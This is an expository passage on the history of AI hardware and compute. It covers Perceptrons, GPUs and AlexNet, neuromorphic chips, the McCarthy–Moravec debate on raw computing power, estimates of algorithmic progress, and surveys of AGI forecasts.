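Cheaper chips are only part of the explanation. Many Lisp machines ran expert systems, programs that imitated a specialist by following hand-written rules. Companies found these programs expensive to maintain, and by the end of the 1980s the market for them had shrunk, whatever hardware they ran on. Partly in response to Japan, the American government's Strategic Computing Initiative spent about $1 billion on hardware and AI between 1983 and 1993, but it didn't produce general machine intelligence either.

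### What *Perceptrons* proved

Neural networks had also begun with special hardware. Frank Rosenblatt's Mark I Perceptron, from the late 1950s, received images through 400 light sensors and used electric motors to adjust its weights. A perceptron adds up its weighted signals and outputs yes if the total is above a threshold. In their book *Perceptrons* (1969), Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert worked out what a perceptron with only one layer of adjustable weights could and could not compute.

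The simplest example has two inputs, and the perceptron should output yes only when exactly one of them is on. When both are off, the total is 0, so the threshold cannot be below 0. When only one is on, the total is that input's weight, so each weight must be above the threshold. The sum of the two weights is then also above the threshold, so any weights that work for the other three cases make the perceptron wrongly output yes when both inputs are on.

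Minsky and Papert proved similar results for whole pictures. To tell whether the number of black dots is odd, a perceptron needs at least one feature detector that takes input from every dot in the picture. To tell whether a shape is in one piece, it needs detectors that take input from more and more dots as the picture grows. These theorems are correct, and faster components would not remove the limits they describe.

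Adding another layer solves the problem. In the two-input example, one middle unit can detect that at least one input is on, and another that both are. The output unit turns on when only the "at least one" unit is active. Minsky and Papert knew that extra layers could add power, but nobody had a good way to train them. They wrote of "our intuitive judgment that the extension is sterile", and presented this as an opinion for others to test. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised backpropagation, which works backwards from an error to find how each weight in every layer should change. Networks with a middle layer then learned small versions of the odd-or-even problem, and later work clearly showed that the opinion was wrong.

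### Three days to learn ten digits

In 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues at Bell Labs trained a network to read handwritten digits from American postal codes. It had 64,660 connections, many of which shared weights, and went through 7,291 examples 23 times. This took three days on a Sun workstation. Training required about six operations per connection for each example, or about 6.5×10¹⁰ in total, so the workstation performed about 250,000 operations a second. In 2022 Andrej Karpathy repeated the training on a laptop in about 90 seconds.

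The network worked, with an error rate of about 5 per cent, but researchers could only guess what a bigger one could do. Training a network with 100 times as many connections on 100 times as many examples would have taken the workstation 82 years. Faster machines existed, but few researchers had access to them. In 1988 Dean Pomerleau and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon trained networks on Warp, a ten-processor parallel computer, at 17 million connections a second.

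### From games to AlexNet

A graphics processing unit, or GPU, draws the pictures in video games. It computes the colour of a million or more pixels many times a second, and can run the same short program for each pixel separately. Its designers therefore fill the chip with simple arithmetic units and devote less of it to running a single sequence of instructions fast.

Neural networks need much the same thing. Suppose a layer has 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, and the network is learning from 128 pictures at once. The chip has to calculate 128,000 totals, each from 1,000 multiplications, and none of the totals depends on another. This is called multiplying two matrices, or tables of numbers. After fetching a weight from memory, the chip can use it for all 128 pictures. This reduces the movement of data, which Dettmers considers the main limit on GPUs.

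In 2004 Kyoung-Su Oh and Keechul Jung ran a network for finding text in images 20 times faster on an ATI Radeon 9700 Pro than on an ordinary processor. The next year Dave Steinkraus, Ian Buck and Patrice Simard trained a small network about three times faster on a GPU. Programmers then had to write their calculations as drawing commands. Nvidia removed this obstacle in 2007 with CUDA, a set of tools for running general programs on its chips. In 2009 Rajat Raina, Anand Madhavan and Andrew Ng reported that their GPU programs ran up to 70 times faster than on a dual-core processor, and cut the training time of a network with 100 million weights from several weeks to about a day.

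The largest of these figures probably overstate the GPU's advantage. In 2010, Victor Lee and colleagues at Intel, which had an obvious interest in the question, carefully tuned 14 kinds of calculation for both types of chip. They found the GPU only 2.5 times faster on average. Even so, GPUs were cheap, easy to buy and improving quickly.

In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton entered the annual ImageNet competition with a network now known as AlexNet. It had 60 million weights and learned from 1.2 million labelled photographs. Training took five to six days on two Nvidia GTX 580 cards, which cost about $500 each. Each card had 3 gigabytes of memory, too little to hold the whole network during training, so the team put half of it on each. The right answer was not among AlexNet's five best guesses for 15.3 per cent of the test pictures, compared with 26.2 per cent for the next best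 entry.

Training AlexNet took roughly 5×10¹⁷ operations. The table shows how long earlier machines would have needed, if they had had enough memory and storage.

| Machine | Operations a second | Time to train AlexNet |
|---|---|---|
| Sun workstation, 1989 (rate in LeCun's experiment) | 2.5×10⁵ | about 60,000 years |
| Connection Machine CM-2, 1987 (peak) | 2.5×10⁹ | about 6 years |
| The largest CM-5 at the US National Security Agency, 1993 (peak) | 6.6×10¹⁰ | about 3 months |
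| Two GTX 580 cards, 2012 (peak) | 3.2×10¹² | about 2 days; the real run took 5 to 6 |

The agency had paid $25 million for its CM-5 even before it doubled the number of processors. If the machine had reached the same share of its peak speed as the graphics cards did, it would have needed about nine months to train AlexNet. One of the most expensive computers of 1993 could therefore just about have trained such a network, though hardly anyone would have spent that much on an unproven idea. No one then had 1.2 million labelled photographs, either. AlexNet also benefited from newer training methods, including a simpler type of unit that made learning several times faster in the team's tests.

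### The hardware lottery

In *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), Sara Hooker, then at Google, says a research idea wins the lottery when it succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than its rivals. She argues that neural networks lost for decades because computers ran them badly, which made a good idea look like a failure. In the newsletter Import AI (2020), Jack Clark likewise attributes a neural-network success to the use of GPUs, since ordinary processors are suited to fast sequential work.

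Hooker contrasts a 2012 Google experiment, which used 16,000 processor cores to learn to recognise cats and other objects, with a version a year later that needed two cores and four GPUs. But in the later paper, Adam Coates and colleagues report using three machines with four GPUs each for a network of that size, which is still a very large reduction in hardware.

The record supports her claim about neural networks, though they also lacked data and some useful methods. Symbolic AI is harder to explain this way, because it had computers designed for its favourite languages, generous funding and most of the field's attention, yet still failed to produce general intelligence. Suitable hardware allows a fair test of an idea but doesn't guarantee that the idea will work. Nobody can list the good ideas that lost and never got a second chance, so nobody can tell how often the lottery has led to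 the wrong idea winning.

Researchers can also influence the odds. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) recommends that they develop algorithms for future hardware before it is widely available, which also gives manufacturers a reason to build it. Something similar happened after AlexNet, when Google designed its TPUs for neural networks and Nvidia added special circuits for multiplying matrices. But *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) warns that chips optimised for transformers could lead researchers to neglect alternatives such as text diffusion, which starts from noise or blanks and refines a whole passage at once.

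These newer specialized chips succeeded where Lisp machines had failed partly because ordinary processors stopped getting much faster at single tasks in the mid-2000s, when higher clock speeds began to produce too much heat. A specialized design therefore kept its lead for longer. Neural networks also gave chip makers a huge market and a single operation to speed up, matrix multiplication.

The builders of AI machines in the 1980s were right that AI would need massive parallelism, but they designed their machines for logic and symbols, and the method that worked, neural networks, needed arithmetic. Their programmes don't show that special hardware for AI was a mistake in principle, because they also had too few customers, too little software and an unsuccessful theory of intelligence.

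### Mead's case for brain-like chips

GPUs run networks loosely modelled on the brain, but they use far more energy per operation than the brain does. In 1990 the chip designer Carver Mead argued that engineers could close this gap only by building "neuromorphic" chips, which would work more like nerve tissue. He estimated that the brain used about 10⁻¹⁶ joules per operation, while a digital computer used 10⁻⁷ and the best digital computer he could imagine would use 10⁻⁹.

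Mead blamed the way digital machines represent numbers. These machines use many transistors as on/off switches to do one multiplication, though a single component can do it through ordinary physics. If a voltage represents a signal and a component's conductance (how easily it lets current through) represents a weight, the current through the component is their product. Currents that meet on one wire add together. With signals of 0.2 and 0.5 and weights of 3 and 2, the wire carries 0.6 + 1.0 = 1.6.

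Mead underestimated digital chips. The H100 uses 7×10⁻¹³ joules per low-precision operation, less than a thousandth of the lowest figure he could imagine, although this counts only the chip and the operation is a simple one. If his estimate for the brain is right, the brain is still about 7,000 times more efficient than the H100. He was right that a large gap would remain, but it has not stopped digital machines from becoming capable.

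### Hinton changes his mind

Geoffrey Hinton extended Mead's idea in 2022. Digital computers use a lot of power partly because a program must behave identically on every chip. Hinton suggested giving up this requirement. Each chip could then learn to use its own quirks, as a brain does, and run on very little power. He called this "mortal computation" because the learned weights would work only on the chip that learned them and would be lost when it failed.

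Backpropagation doesn't suit such a chip, because it requires an accurate model of what the hardware does. Hinton therefore proposed the forward-forward algorithm, which doesn't need to send errors backwards through the network. The network receives real and fake examples, and each layer learns to respond strongly to the real ones and weakly to the fake ones.

In *Geoffrey Hinton*, an interview from the week in 2023 when Hinton left Google, Brindle asked him what had become of the idea. Hinton said that the algorithm worked much less well than backpropagation when he scaled it up. At about the same time, he saw what large language models could do. Together, these observations made him doubt his "fifty year-old assumption" that making artificial networks more like real ones would make them better.

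He now thought the advantage of digital machines was that identical copies can share what they learn. Suppose two copies of a model train on different texts, and training would raise a certain weight by 0.02 in one and 0.04 in the other. If both raise it by the average, 0.03, each learns something from both texts. This works only if the weight does the same thing in both copies, so mortal computers can't do it. They would have to learn from one another's examples, as people do. Hinton (2023), in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, concluded that large-scale digital computation is "probably far better at acquiring knowledge" than biology.

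He told Brindle that a sentence conveys a few hundred bits, while copies of a large model can exchange trillions at a time. At 300 bits a sentence and one sentence every five seconds, a person would need about 3,400 years to speak as many bits as Llama 3.1's weights contain. But bits are a poor measure of knowledge. In 2017 Yujun Lin and colleagues compressed the updates that copies exchange during training by a factor of 270 to 600 without losing accuracy. Dividing the speaker's 3,400 years by 600 still leaves more than five years.

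Hinton's argument is strong on how much machines can learn in total. According to MIT Sloan, he said that models have far fewer connections than people but know a thousand times as much. His argument is weaker on how efficiently machines learn, because Llama 3.1 was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, thousands of times more words than anyone hears or reads in a lifetime. One algorithm's poor results also don't rule out a better one for analogue chips.

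### Neuromorphic chips in 2026

Most large neuromorphic systems today are digital, unlike Mead's, but they resemble the brain in other ways. They keep memory next to the processing units, and their artificial neurons use little energy until they send a spike. Intel's largest, Hala Point, is at Sandia National Laboratories in New Mexico. According to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), it has 1.15 billion artificial neurons on 1,152 Loihi 2 chips, or about one artificial neuron for every 75 neurons in a human brain. Intel says it uses at most 2,600 watts, which is 130 times what a brain uses.

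*Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports about 16 trillion operations a second per watt for Loihi 2, against 6.4 trillion for SpiNNaker2, a rival chip, and 5.65 trillion for the H100. The H100's figure is based on its peak speed when it can skip half the weights, and is about half as high otherwise. Loihi 2 is therefore three to six times as efficient as the H100 on this measure, a useful gain but far below the factor of 7,000 implied by Mead's estimate. Loihi 2 is also a small chip, and it would take more than a hundred of them to match the H100's total speed.

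Results on particular tasks can be better. *Spike-driven Large Language Model* (2026) cites a test in which language models on Loihi 2 used up to ten times less energy than on edge GPUs, the small GPUs in portable devices. The models' weights took only the values −1, 0 and 1, so the chip could replace multiplication with adding, subtracting or doing nothing. *Chinese team’s brain-mimicking chip ‘up to 478 times faster than Nvidia GPU’* (Chik, July 2026) reports the claim that a Peking University chip, which stores and processes data in the same memory array, was up to 478 times faster than Nvidia's A100, a GPU from 2020. *Chinese researchers develops world's first neural dynamical system chip* (Kira, 2026) gives a range of 50 to 478 times, for the single task of reconstructing the surface of the brain's cortex.

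Neuromorphic chips have not displaced GPUs in large-scale AI. A Loihi 2 chip holds up to 120 million synapses, so storing Llama 3.1's 405 billion weights at one per synapse would take about 3,400 chips, nearly three times as many as Hala Point has. *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* identifies software, training and finding suitable applications as the main obstacles, and describes robots and low-power devices as a more natural use for the technology. Most neuromorphic chips still run networks trained on GPUs or other conventional hardware.

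## Experiments with hardware or software held fixed

John McCarthy and his student Hans Moravec disagreed about whether AI was short of computing power or short of ideas. In *What is Artificial Intelligence?*, McCarthy (2007) wrote that, in his opinion, "the computers of 30 years ago were fast enough" for AI, "if only we knew how to program them". If a computer needed a huge amount of calculation to match a person, he took this as a sign that its programmers didn't understand the task. He accepted that many processors are faster than one, but saw no other benefit in using them, writing that "Parallelism itself presents no advantages."

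Thirty years earlier, *The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence* (Moravec, 1976) had called the PDP-10 a million times too slow. Moravec compared AI with early aviation. Inventors with weak engines had to design a nearly perfect wing before they could take off, but "with enough power anything will fly", and people can then improve a bad aeroplane by flying it. He thought AI researchers were wasting years on shortcuts that might not exist. He also estimated that a researcher who shared a PDP-10 and used a convenient but slow programming language had about a thousandth of the machine's power.

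McCarthy replied within three weeks. In *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), he doubted that the ideas of the time would produce human-level intelligence even with a billion times the processing power. He thought existing computers could achieve it if somebody programmed them well enough, but conceded that the shortest path "may well include the million-fold increase".

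McCarthy also saw a way to test the claim. By Moravec's figures, human vision applies about 1,000 operations to each image, and a PDP-10 took 160 seconds per operation, so it would need about 44 hours to process one image fully. If speed were the only obstacle, Moravec could show the machine understanding a picture by running it for two days. McCarthy remarked that Moravec had already used several times that much computer time.

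Nobody in 1976 could run this test, because nobody knew which 1,000 operations to apply. Hardware and software have since improved together, so it is hard to tell from the historical record which mattered more. Later experimenters separated their effects by holding one fixed and changing the other.

### The same chess program at different depths

In 1982 Ken Thompson, one of the builders of the chess machine Belle, changed only how far ahead its program looked. *A New Self-Play Experiment in Computer Chess* (Heinz, 2000) describes the design. Versions that looked from 3 to 8 plies ahead (a ply is one player's turn) each played 20 games against the version that looked one ply further. An extra ply was worth 246 rating points on average, and a player with that advantage should score about 80 per cent. Each ply took roughly 5.5 times as much calculation, so doubling the speed was worth about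 100 points. Thompson and Joe Condon repeated the experiment in 1983 with 300 games and got 217 points a ply.

Heinz objected that 20 games are too few. A score of 80 per cent over 20 games is compatible with a true expected score of about 63 to 98 per cent, or a rating advantage of about 90 to more than 600 points. He therefore had a commercial program, Fritz 6, play between 1,050 and 3,000 games against itself at each pair of depths. Looking 6 plies ahead instead of 5 gained 159 rating points, but looking 12 ahead instead of 11 gained only 84. The deeper version still lost about one game in nine, but draws rose from 31 to 52 per cent.

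Points gained per extra ply are hard to compare across programs. A contributor to the forum discussion *Computer Chess Strength* put the gain at about 50 points in modern programs, but these programs skip so many moves that an extra ply often takes less than twice the time.

These experiments support Moravec for tasks where programmers already had a method that worked. More computing power made the method stronger without new ideas, though each increase helped less than the last.

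### A modern chess program on old processors

In 2020 Michael Hippke asked when a computer could have beaten the world champion if programmers had already known what they know now. He made Stockfish 8, a free chess program from 2016, examine fewer and fewer positions, as it would have to on a slower computer. It played thousands of games against itself and older programs, which let him rate every version on one scale.

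| Computer speed (MIPS) | Stockfish 8's rating | Points lost if the speed halves |
|---|---|---|
| 139,814 | 3,407 | 32 |
| 8,738 | 3,290 | 30 |
| 546 | 3,125 | 74 |
| 68 | 2,831 | 160 |
| 8.5 | 2,219 | 309 |

Stockfish matched Garry Kasparov's rating of about 2,850 while running at about 70 MIPS, the speed of a 486 processor sold for desktop computers in 1994. Moravec estimated that Deep Blue had the equivalent of 3 million MIPS. McCarthy wrote in 2007 that a better understanding of chess would allow programs to play at human level with far less computation. He was right, although Stockfish still relies on search rather than the human methods he had in mind.

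Hippke didn't run Stockfish on a real 486. He also gave it a gigabyte of memory, which hardly any desktop computer had in 1994, though memory makes only a small difference to its rating. His conversion to MIPS could be off by a factor of about two, which would move the date by a year or two.

The bottom of the table is less favourable to McCarthy. A PDP-10 ran at about 1 MIPS, three halvings below the speed in the last row. If each halving lowered Stockfish's rating by at least 300 points, it would be rated about 1,300 at best on a PDP-10, the level of a weak club player. Hippke also found that Stockfish's advantage over older programs shrinks on very slow machines.

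*Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* describes the reverse experiment. Rebel 6, a program from the 1990s, lost all 1,000 games against the latest Stockfish, which showed that it was worse but not by how much. The paper also compares Stockfish 3, from 2013, with Stockfish 13, from 2021. The older version needed 32 times as much computing to play equally well, while good desktop processors had become only about eight times faster. In very short games, at least, software had improved play more than hardware had over those eight years.

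Johannes Fichte, Markus Hecher and Stefan Szeider ran a similar contest in 2020 with programs that find true-or-false values satisfying a long list of conditions, a standard problem in logic. New programs on a 20-year-old computer did slightly better than 20-year-old programs on a new one.

### A 1989 network with modern methods

Andrej Karpathy repeated the training of LeCun's digit reader about 3,000 times faster than the original. He then added later inventions one after another while keeping the network's size almost unchanged. He used shrunken pictures from a newer collection of digits because, as far as he knew, the original postal data no longer existed.

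| Version | Training examples | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| LeCun's original, 1989 | 7,291 | 5.0% |
| Karpathy's copy | 7,291 | 4.1% |
| With a modern error measure and a modern method of adjusting weights | 7,291 | 3.6% |
| Also shifting the pictures slightly at random | 7,291 | 2.2% |
| Also switching off random units during training, and using simpler units | 7,291 | 1.6% |
| The 1989 methods with more data | 50,000 | 2.7% |
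| Modern methods with more data | 50,000 | 1.25% |

Better methods therefore removed about 60 per cent of the errors without a larger network or more data, but they needed nearly four times as much training, which would have taken the workstation about 12 days instead of three. More data also helped on its own. After that Karpathy ran out of easy improvements, and he thought further progress would need a larger network and therefore a faster computer.

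Karpathy's results show what LeCun's team could have achieved if they had known which changes to make. Finding those changes takes many runs, most of which fail. A hundred 12-day runs would have occupied the workstation for more than three years, whereas Karpathy's laptop could finish each one in minutes.

### Language models on old computers

In December 2024 the company EXO Labs ran small language models on a Windows 98 computer with 128 megabytes of memory. It had bought the machine on eBay for £118.88, according to its *Running Llama on Windows 98*. The processor was a 350 MHz Pentium II, according to Tom's Hardware. A model with 260,000 weights produced 39 tokens a second, and one with 15 million weights produced about one, PC Gamer's *Forget megabucks Nvidia GPUs, apparently all you need to run an LLM* reports. Both models had learned to write simple children's stories. Llama 3.2, with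 a billion weights, produced 0.0093 tokens a second, according to TechSpot, so an answer of 100 tokens would take three hours.

In all three cases the processor handled roughly 10 to 15 million weights a second. At that rate Llama 3.1, with its 405 billion weights, would take about nine hours to produce each token, even if the machine could store the model.

Training is far less feasible. Meta trained the billion-weight model on up to 9 trillion tokens, which took about 7×10²² operations. The Pentium II would have needed roughly 90 million years to perform them.

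An old computer can train a small enough network. The hobby project *ATTN/11* trained a transformer in five and a half minutes on a PDP-11/34A, a small computer from the 1970s. According to BestHub's *Training a Transformer on a 1970s PDP‑11 Takes Only 5.5 Minutes*, the network has 1,216 weights and learns to reverse a list of digits. Hackaday's *Training A Transformer With 1970s-era Technology* (2026) explains that the program fits into 32 kilobytes of memory by looking up difficult calculations in precomputed tables, and that careful tuning cut the training time from hours or days. The project's builder already knew that transformers work, which nobody knew in the 1970s.

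### Measuring algorithmic progress

In 2020, Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, then at OpenAI, measured algorithmic progress by fixing a level of performance, AlexNet's accuracy on ImageNet, and measuring how much compute later networks needed to reach it. They trained each network from published code until it matched AlexNet, and counted the operations. A network from 2019 needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet, from 2012, so the requirement had halved about every 16 months. This 44-fold reduction is the one behind Ajeya Cotra's forecast. Over the same seven years, the usual improvement in chips would have cut the cost of training only elevenfold.

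The same paper found faster progress in translation and games. A new translation method matched the performance of a system from three years earlier with 61 times less compute. AlphaZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo Zero, matched its predecessor's performance a year later with an eighth of the compute.

Researchers seldom retrain old language models, so in 2024 Anson Ho and colleagues used statistics to estimate how much methods had improved. They collected results from more than 200 models released between 2012 and 2023 and fitted an equation in which a model's errors fall as it gets larger, learns from more text or comes from a later year. They treated the effect of the year as the effect of better methods, and estimated that the compute needed for a given result had halved every 8 months, with a likely range of 5 to 14 months. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu had used a similar method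 for image recognition and estimated a halving time of 9 months.

The weakness of this approach is that newer models were usually larger too. If a new method works better in large models than in small ones, the equation's estimate of steady improvement in methods can include some of the benefit of size.

Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT tested this possibility in 2025. They calculated that the earlier estimate implied a 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023. Then they removed inventions from a small modern model to see how much each had contributed. Together, the inventions they tested accounted for less than a tenfold gain. Others described in the literature accounted for less than another tenfold, so the total was under 100-fold.

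Most of the missing gain came from replacing an older type of network, the LSTM, with the transformer, whose advantage grows with scale. Suppose one method needs 10¹⁰ operations to reach some result and a better one needs 10⁹, a tenfold saving. For a harder result, they might need 10²⁰ and 10¹⁸, a hundredfold saving from the same invention. By extrapolating to the largest models, Gundlach and colleagues could explain a gain of about 6,900-fold.

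The highest figure here is a guess by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who suggested in January 2025 that methods were becoming about four times as efficient each year. He had access to unpublished results.

| Estimate | What it covers | Fall in compute needed, per year |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues, small scale | Language models, 2012–2023 | less than about 1.5-fold |
| Hernandez and Brown | Image recognition at AlexNet's level, 2012–2019 | 1.7-fold |
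| Gundlach and colleagues, largest scale | Language models, 2012–2023 | 2.2-fold |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | Image recognition | 2.5-fold |
| Ho and colleagues | Language models, 2012–2023 | 2.8-fold (range 1.8 to 5.3) |
| Amodei | Leading language models around 2025 | about 4-fold |

Over ten years these differences become large, with an annual rate of 1.5 giving a 58-fold gain and a rate of 4 giving a gain of about a million. Some of the spread comes from the choice of target, since a fixed target like AlexNet's accuracy becomes easy and nobody designs new methods to reach it with less computation. Estimates also differ in what they count as a better method. Cleaner training text and extra training after the main run can greatly improve a model's answers but have little effect on how well it predicts an old collection of text. Much of the remaining spread comes from scale.

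A result from early 2026 fits the lower estimates for small models. Karpathy reported training a model as good as OpenAI's GPT-2 for about $73, compared with about $43,000 in 2019. The cost fell about 2.5-fold a year, but part of that came from cheaper computing, so the methods alone must have improved more slowly.

Scale matters to the dispute between McCarthy and Moravec because it limits how much modern methods could help on an old machine. On a small computer, the methods of 2023 would give a gain of less than a factor of 100, rather than 22,000.

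### What a PDP-10 could run

McCarthy's proposed test of vision is now possible, at least in theory. In 2016 Forrest Iandola and colleagues published SqueezeNet, which matches AlexNet's accuracy and can be compressed to less than half a megabyte. A PDP-10 with full memory had about 1.2 megabytes. SqueezeNet needs nearly a billion pairs of multiplications and additions to label a photograph. If a PDP-10 took 20 microseconds for each pair, it would finish in about five and a half hours, well within McCarthy's limit of 44. It might have to move intermediate results to disk, which would slow it down somewhat.

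McCarthy was therefore right that the computers of the 1970s could do much more than anybody knew how to make them do. But labelling a photograph is a small part of vision, and people do it much faster than the five hours a PDP-10 would need. To process ten images a second, as Moravec assumed the eye does, SqueezeNet would need about 200,000 PDP-10s. In 1976 Moravec had estimated that human vision would need 100,000. The two figures are close partly by luck, since a network that saw as well as a person would need more computing power than SqueezeNet, but he was right that existing machines were far too slow to see in real time. In *Ripples and Puddles*, a later essay, he called the belief that hardware was already sufficient plausible for reasoning but "preposterous for sensing".

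Even for reasoning, no experiment supports McCarthy's larger claim about human-level intelligence. Language models that can discuss a wide range of subjects have at least hundreds of millions of weights, and a billion weights fill about 500 megabytes even at 4 bits each, about 400 times the memory of a PDP-10. McCarthy's claim is hard to refute because a far smaller program that nobody has written might exist, and fifty years of failing to find one is only weak evidence that it doesn't.

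### What it could train

Moravec was much closer to the truth about training. At the same speed, a PDP-10 would have needed about 160,000 years to train AlexNet. The best method of 2019 would have reduced that to about 3,600 years. With the million-fold increase he asked for, the original training would have taken about two months.

McCarthy was right that a million-fold increase would not have been enough by itself. Researchers in 1976 also lacked a good training method and enough labelled photographs. The increase would also have been far too small for the systems that now come closest to general intelligence. A million PDP-10s would have needed about 12 million years to train Llama 3.1, and a billion would have needed about 12,000 years.

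More computing power would probably have helped people find the missing ideas sooner, as Moravec argued in his comparison with aeroplanes. LeCun's *Deep Learning Hardware* (2019) says that the available hardware and software tools greatly influenced neural network research. New Savanna (2026) quotes a vision researcher who spent months at Oxford designing networks by hand, until a simple system with far more training compute beat those networks in early 2021. The researcher then found the same lesson in Moravec's 1976 essay.

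How much computing power it takes to discover new methods is less clear. In 2025 Peter Barnett listed 36 inventions used to train the leading models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated the compute used to develop each one. He concluded that researchers could have made about half of them with no more than eight H100 chips. That is very little hardware by the standards of 2025, but its peak speed is about that of 80 billion PDP-10s.

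## Surveys and studies of forecasting records

Most of the people quoted so far said something striking enough to be remembered, so they may not represent their field. Surveys and large collections of old predictions give a broader view of how well researchers have judged the prospects of AI.

### Michie's poll

A 1972 opinion poll asked 67 British and American computer scientists working in or close to machine intelligence to estimate how many years would pass before a computing system showed intelligence at the adult human level. *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence* (Michie, 1973) reported the results. According to *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* (Muehlhauser, 2016), 27 per cent said 20 years or less, 32 per cent said 20 to 50 years, and 42 per cent said more than 50.

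Respondents who expected such a system by 1992 or by 2022 were wrong. In 2022 the best systems could write fluent text but could not do most of an adult's work. The other 42 per cent were right that it would take more than fifty years. Most respondents were too optimistic, but less so than the field's reputation suggests. Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, noted that their median answer of fifty years was longer than the 30 to 40 years typical of later surveys.

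The scale was coarse, so someone who expected a wait of 35 years had to choose between 20 and 50. AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* adds that Michie hardly described the method and that it is unclear whether he ran the poll himself. The published results don't include reasons, so nobody can tell how many respondents had hardware in mind. Michie wrote that forecasters had no objective basis for predicting how fast machine intelligence would develop, and that he could only record samples of opinion.

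### What experts thought hardware would contribute

A later survey did cover hardware. For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Müller and Bostrom invited about 550 people to answer a questionnaire in 2012 and 2013, and 170 did. Respondents ticked the research approaches that might contribute most to building a machine that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person.

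Cognitive science led with 48 per cent, followed by algorithms learned from neuroscience and designs that integrate several mental abilities in one system, with 42 per cent each. Neural networks came fourth with 40 per cent, faster hardware fifth with 37 and large datasets sixth with 36. Modern language models combine the last three.

Respondents who ticked hardware in Müller and Bostrom's survey indicated only that they expected it to help, not how much they thought progress depended on it. Müller and Bostrom found no relevant correlation between the approaches people chose and the dates they gave, so those who chose faster computers did not, as a group, expect AI noticeably sooner than those who chose cognitive science.

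### How far the dates have moved

The same respondents' median estimate was that such a machine would have an even chance of existing by 2040. But 72 of the 170 answers came from attendees of AGI conferences, who replied at a much higher rate than the rest. Their median was also 2040, while the medians of the other three groups ranged from 2048 to 2050.

Müller and Bostrom also describe earlier polls. At a 2006 conference for the fiftieth anniversary of the Dartmouth workshop, 41 per cent of those who answered thought machines would need more than 50 years to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41 per cent thought they never would. At a 2011 conference in Oxford, the median estimate from 35 people for when human-level machine intelligence would arrive was 2050.

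*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the research organisation RAND, compares two surveys in which AI researchers estimated when machines would outperform people at every task. The median estimate moved 13 years earlier, from 2060 in the 2022 survey to 2047 in the 2023 survey. Language models wrote most of the review's first draft, which RAND's researchers checked and revised.

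According to the review, written in early 2026, the 2023 survey was the most recent large one. The review also describes a 2025 survey of the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, whose members disagreed widely even about a narrower goal, whether AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem (one of seven famous problems in mathematics) by 2040. A quarter of them put the chance at 81 per cent, and another quarter put it at only 30 per cent.

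| Survey | What machines would be able to do | Median date | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michie's poll, 1972 | Match adult human intelligence | 2022 | 50 |
| Dartmouth anniversary, 2006 | Simulate every aspect of human intelligence | After 2056 | More than 50 |
| Oxford conference, 2011 | Match human intelligence | 2050 | 39 |
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | Do most professions as well as a typical person | 2040 | About 27 |
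| AI researchers, 2022 | Outperform people at every task | 2060 | 38 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Outperform people at every task | 2047 | 24 |

Only the 2022 and 2023 surveys are similar enough to compare directly. The others had different questions and respondents, so the table doesn't show that experts became more pessimistic between 2013 and 2022.

Even small changes in wording can shift forecasts substantially. In 2023 researchers also estimated when machines could fully automate human labour, and their median was 2116, 69 years later than the date for outperforming people at every task. Some may have allowed time for businesses to adopt the machines. But jobs consist of tasks, so such a large gap suggests that many respondents had no settled forecast and were reacting to how the question was worded.

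Forecasts on the prediction website Metaculus have moved further. According to Sarma and colleagues, the median forecast date for AGI there was about 2070 in 2020 and about 2033 in early 2026. A Metaculus question needs a definition that someone can check, and the site's version of AGI is easier to achieve than the machines described in most of the surveys.

### Ninety-five dated predictions

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, studied published predictions. Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter of the Singularity Institute, which worked on the risks of advanced AI, had searched literature from 1950 onward and found 257 predictions about AI, 95 of which were about when human-level AI would arrive.

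Stuart Armstrong reduced each of the 95 predictions to a single year. If someone gave a range, he took the midpoint and rounded down, so "between 2020 and 2035" became 2027. If someone gave a year with a 50 per cent chance, he used that year. He labelled 62 predictions as expert and 33 as non-expert.

Predictions of AI 16 to 25 years ahead were especially common. Of the experts' 62 predictions, 21 (34 per cent) fell in that range, as did 13 of the non-experts' 33 (39 per cent). The 15 predictions that had already failed by 2012 had a similar pattern. The predictions in the database did not fit the popular joke that experts predict AI just in time to save them from death. The researchers could estimate the predictor's life expectancy for 55 of the predictions, and only 12 of these gave a date within five years of the predictor's expected death.

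The dates were also very spread out. Excluding those after 2100, the standard deviation was 26 years for experts and 27 for non-experts. Even if the experts' average date turns out to be exactly right, these expert predictions will have a typical (root-mean-square) error of 26 years, and the error will be larger if the average is wrong.

Two groups can spread their guesses in the same way while one is more often right, as Armstrong and Sotala acknowledged, so the similarity between expert and non-expert forecasts does not show that experts are no more accurate. The habit of predicting AI "in about twenty years" also does not make every such forecast wrong. The prediction was wrong in 1965, but a 2010 forecast of AI in 16 to 25 years pointed to 2026–2035, which many forecasters still consider plausible.

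The comparison with failed predictions is also weak because, until human-level AI arrives, a dated prediction of it can only fail or remain open. Every settled prediction is therefore a failure, and would be even if most of the open ones were about to come true.

### Who gets onto the list

A collection of published predictions also depends on who chose to publish. Suppose 10 of 100 researchers expect AI within twenty years and the other 90 expect it much later. If 5 of the 10 optimists publish a date but only 5 of the other 90 do, half of the published dates will be optimistic, although only a tenth of the researchers are. Something like this may have happened in the early years of AI. Muehlhauser notes that most early papers gave no date, and that sceptics had less reason to write one down. Grace found only eleven other predictions from before 1980 in the database, while 63 people had answered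 the question in Michie's poll.

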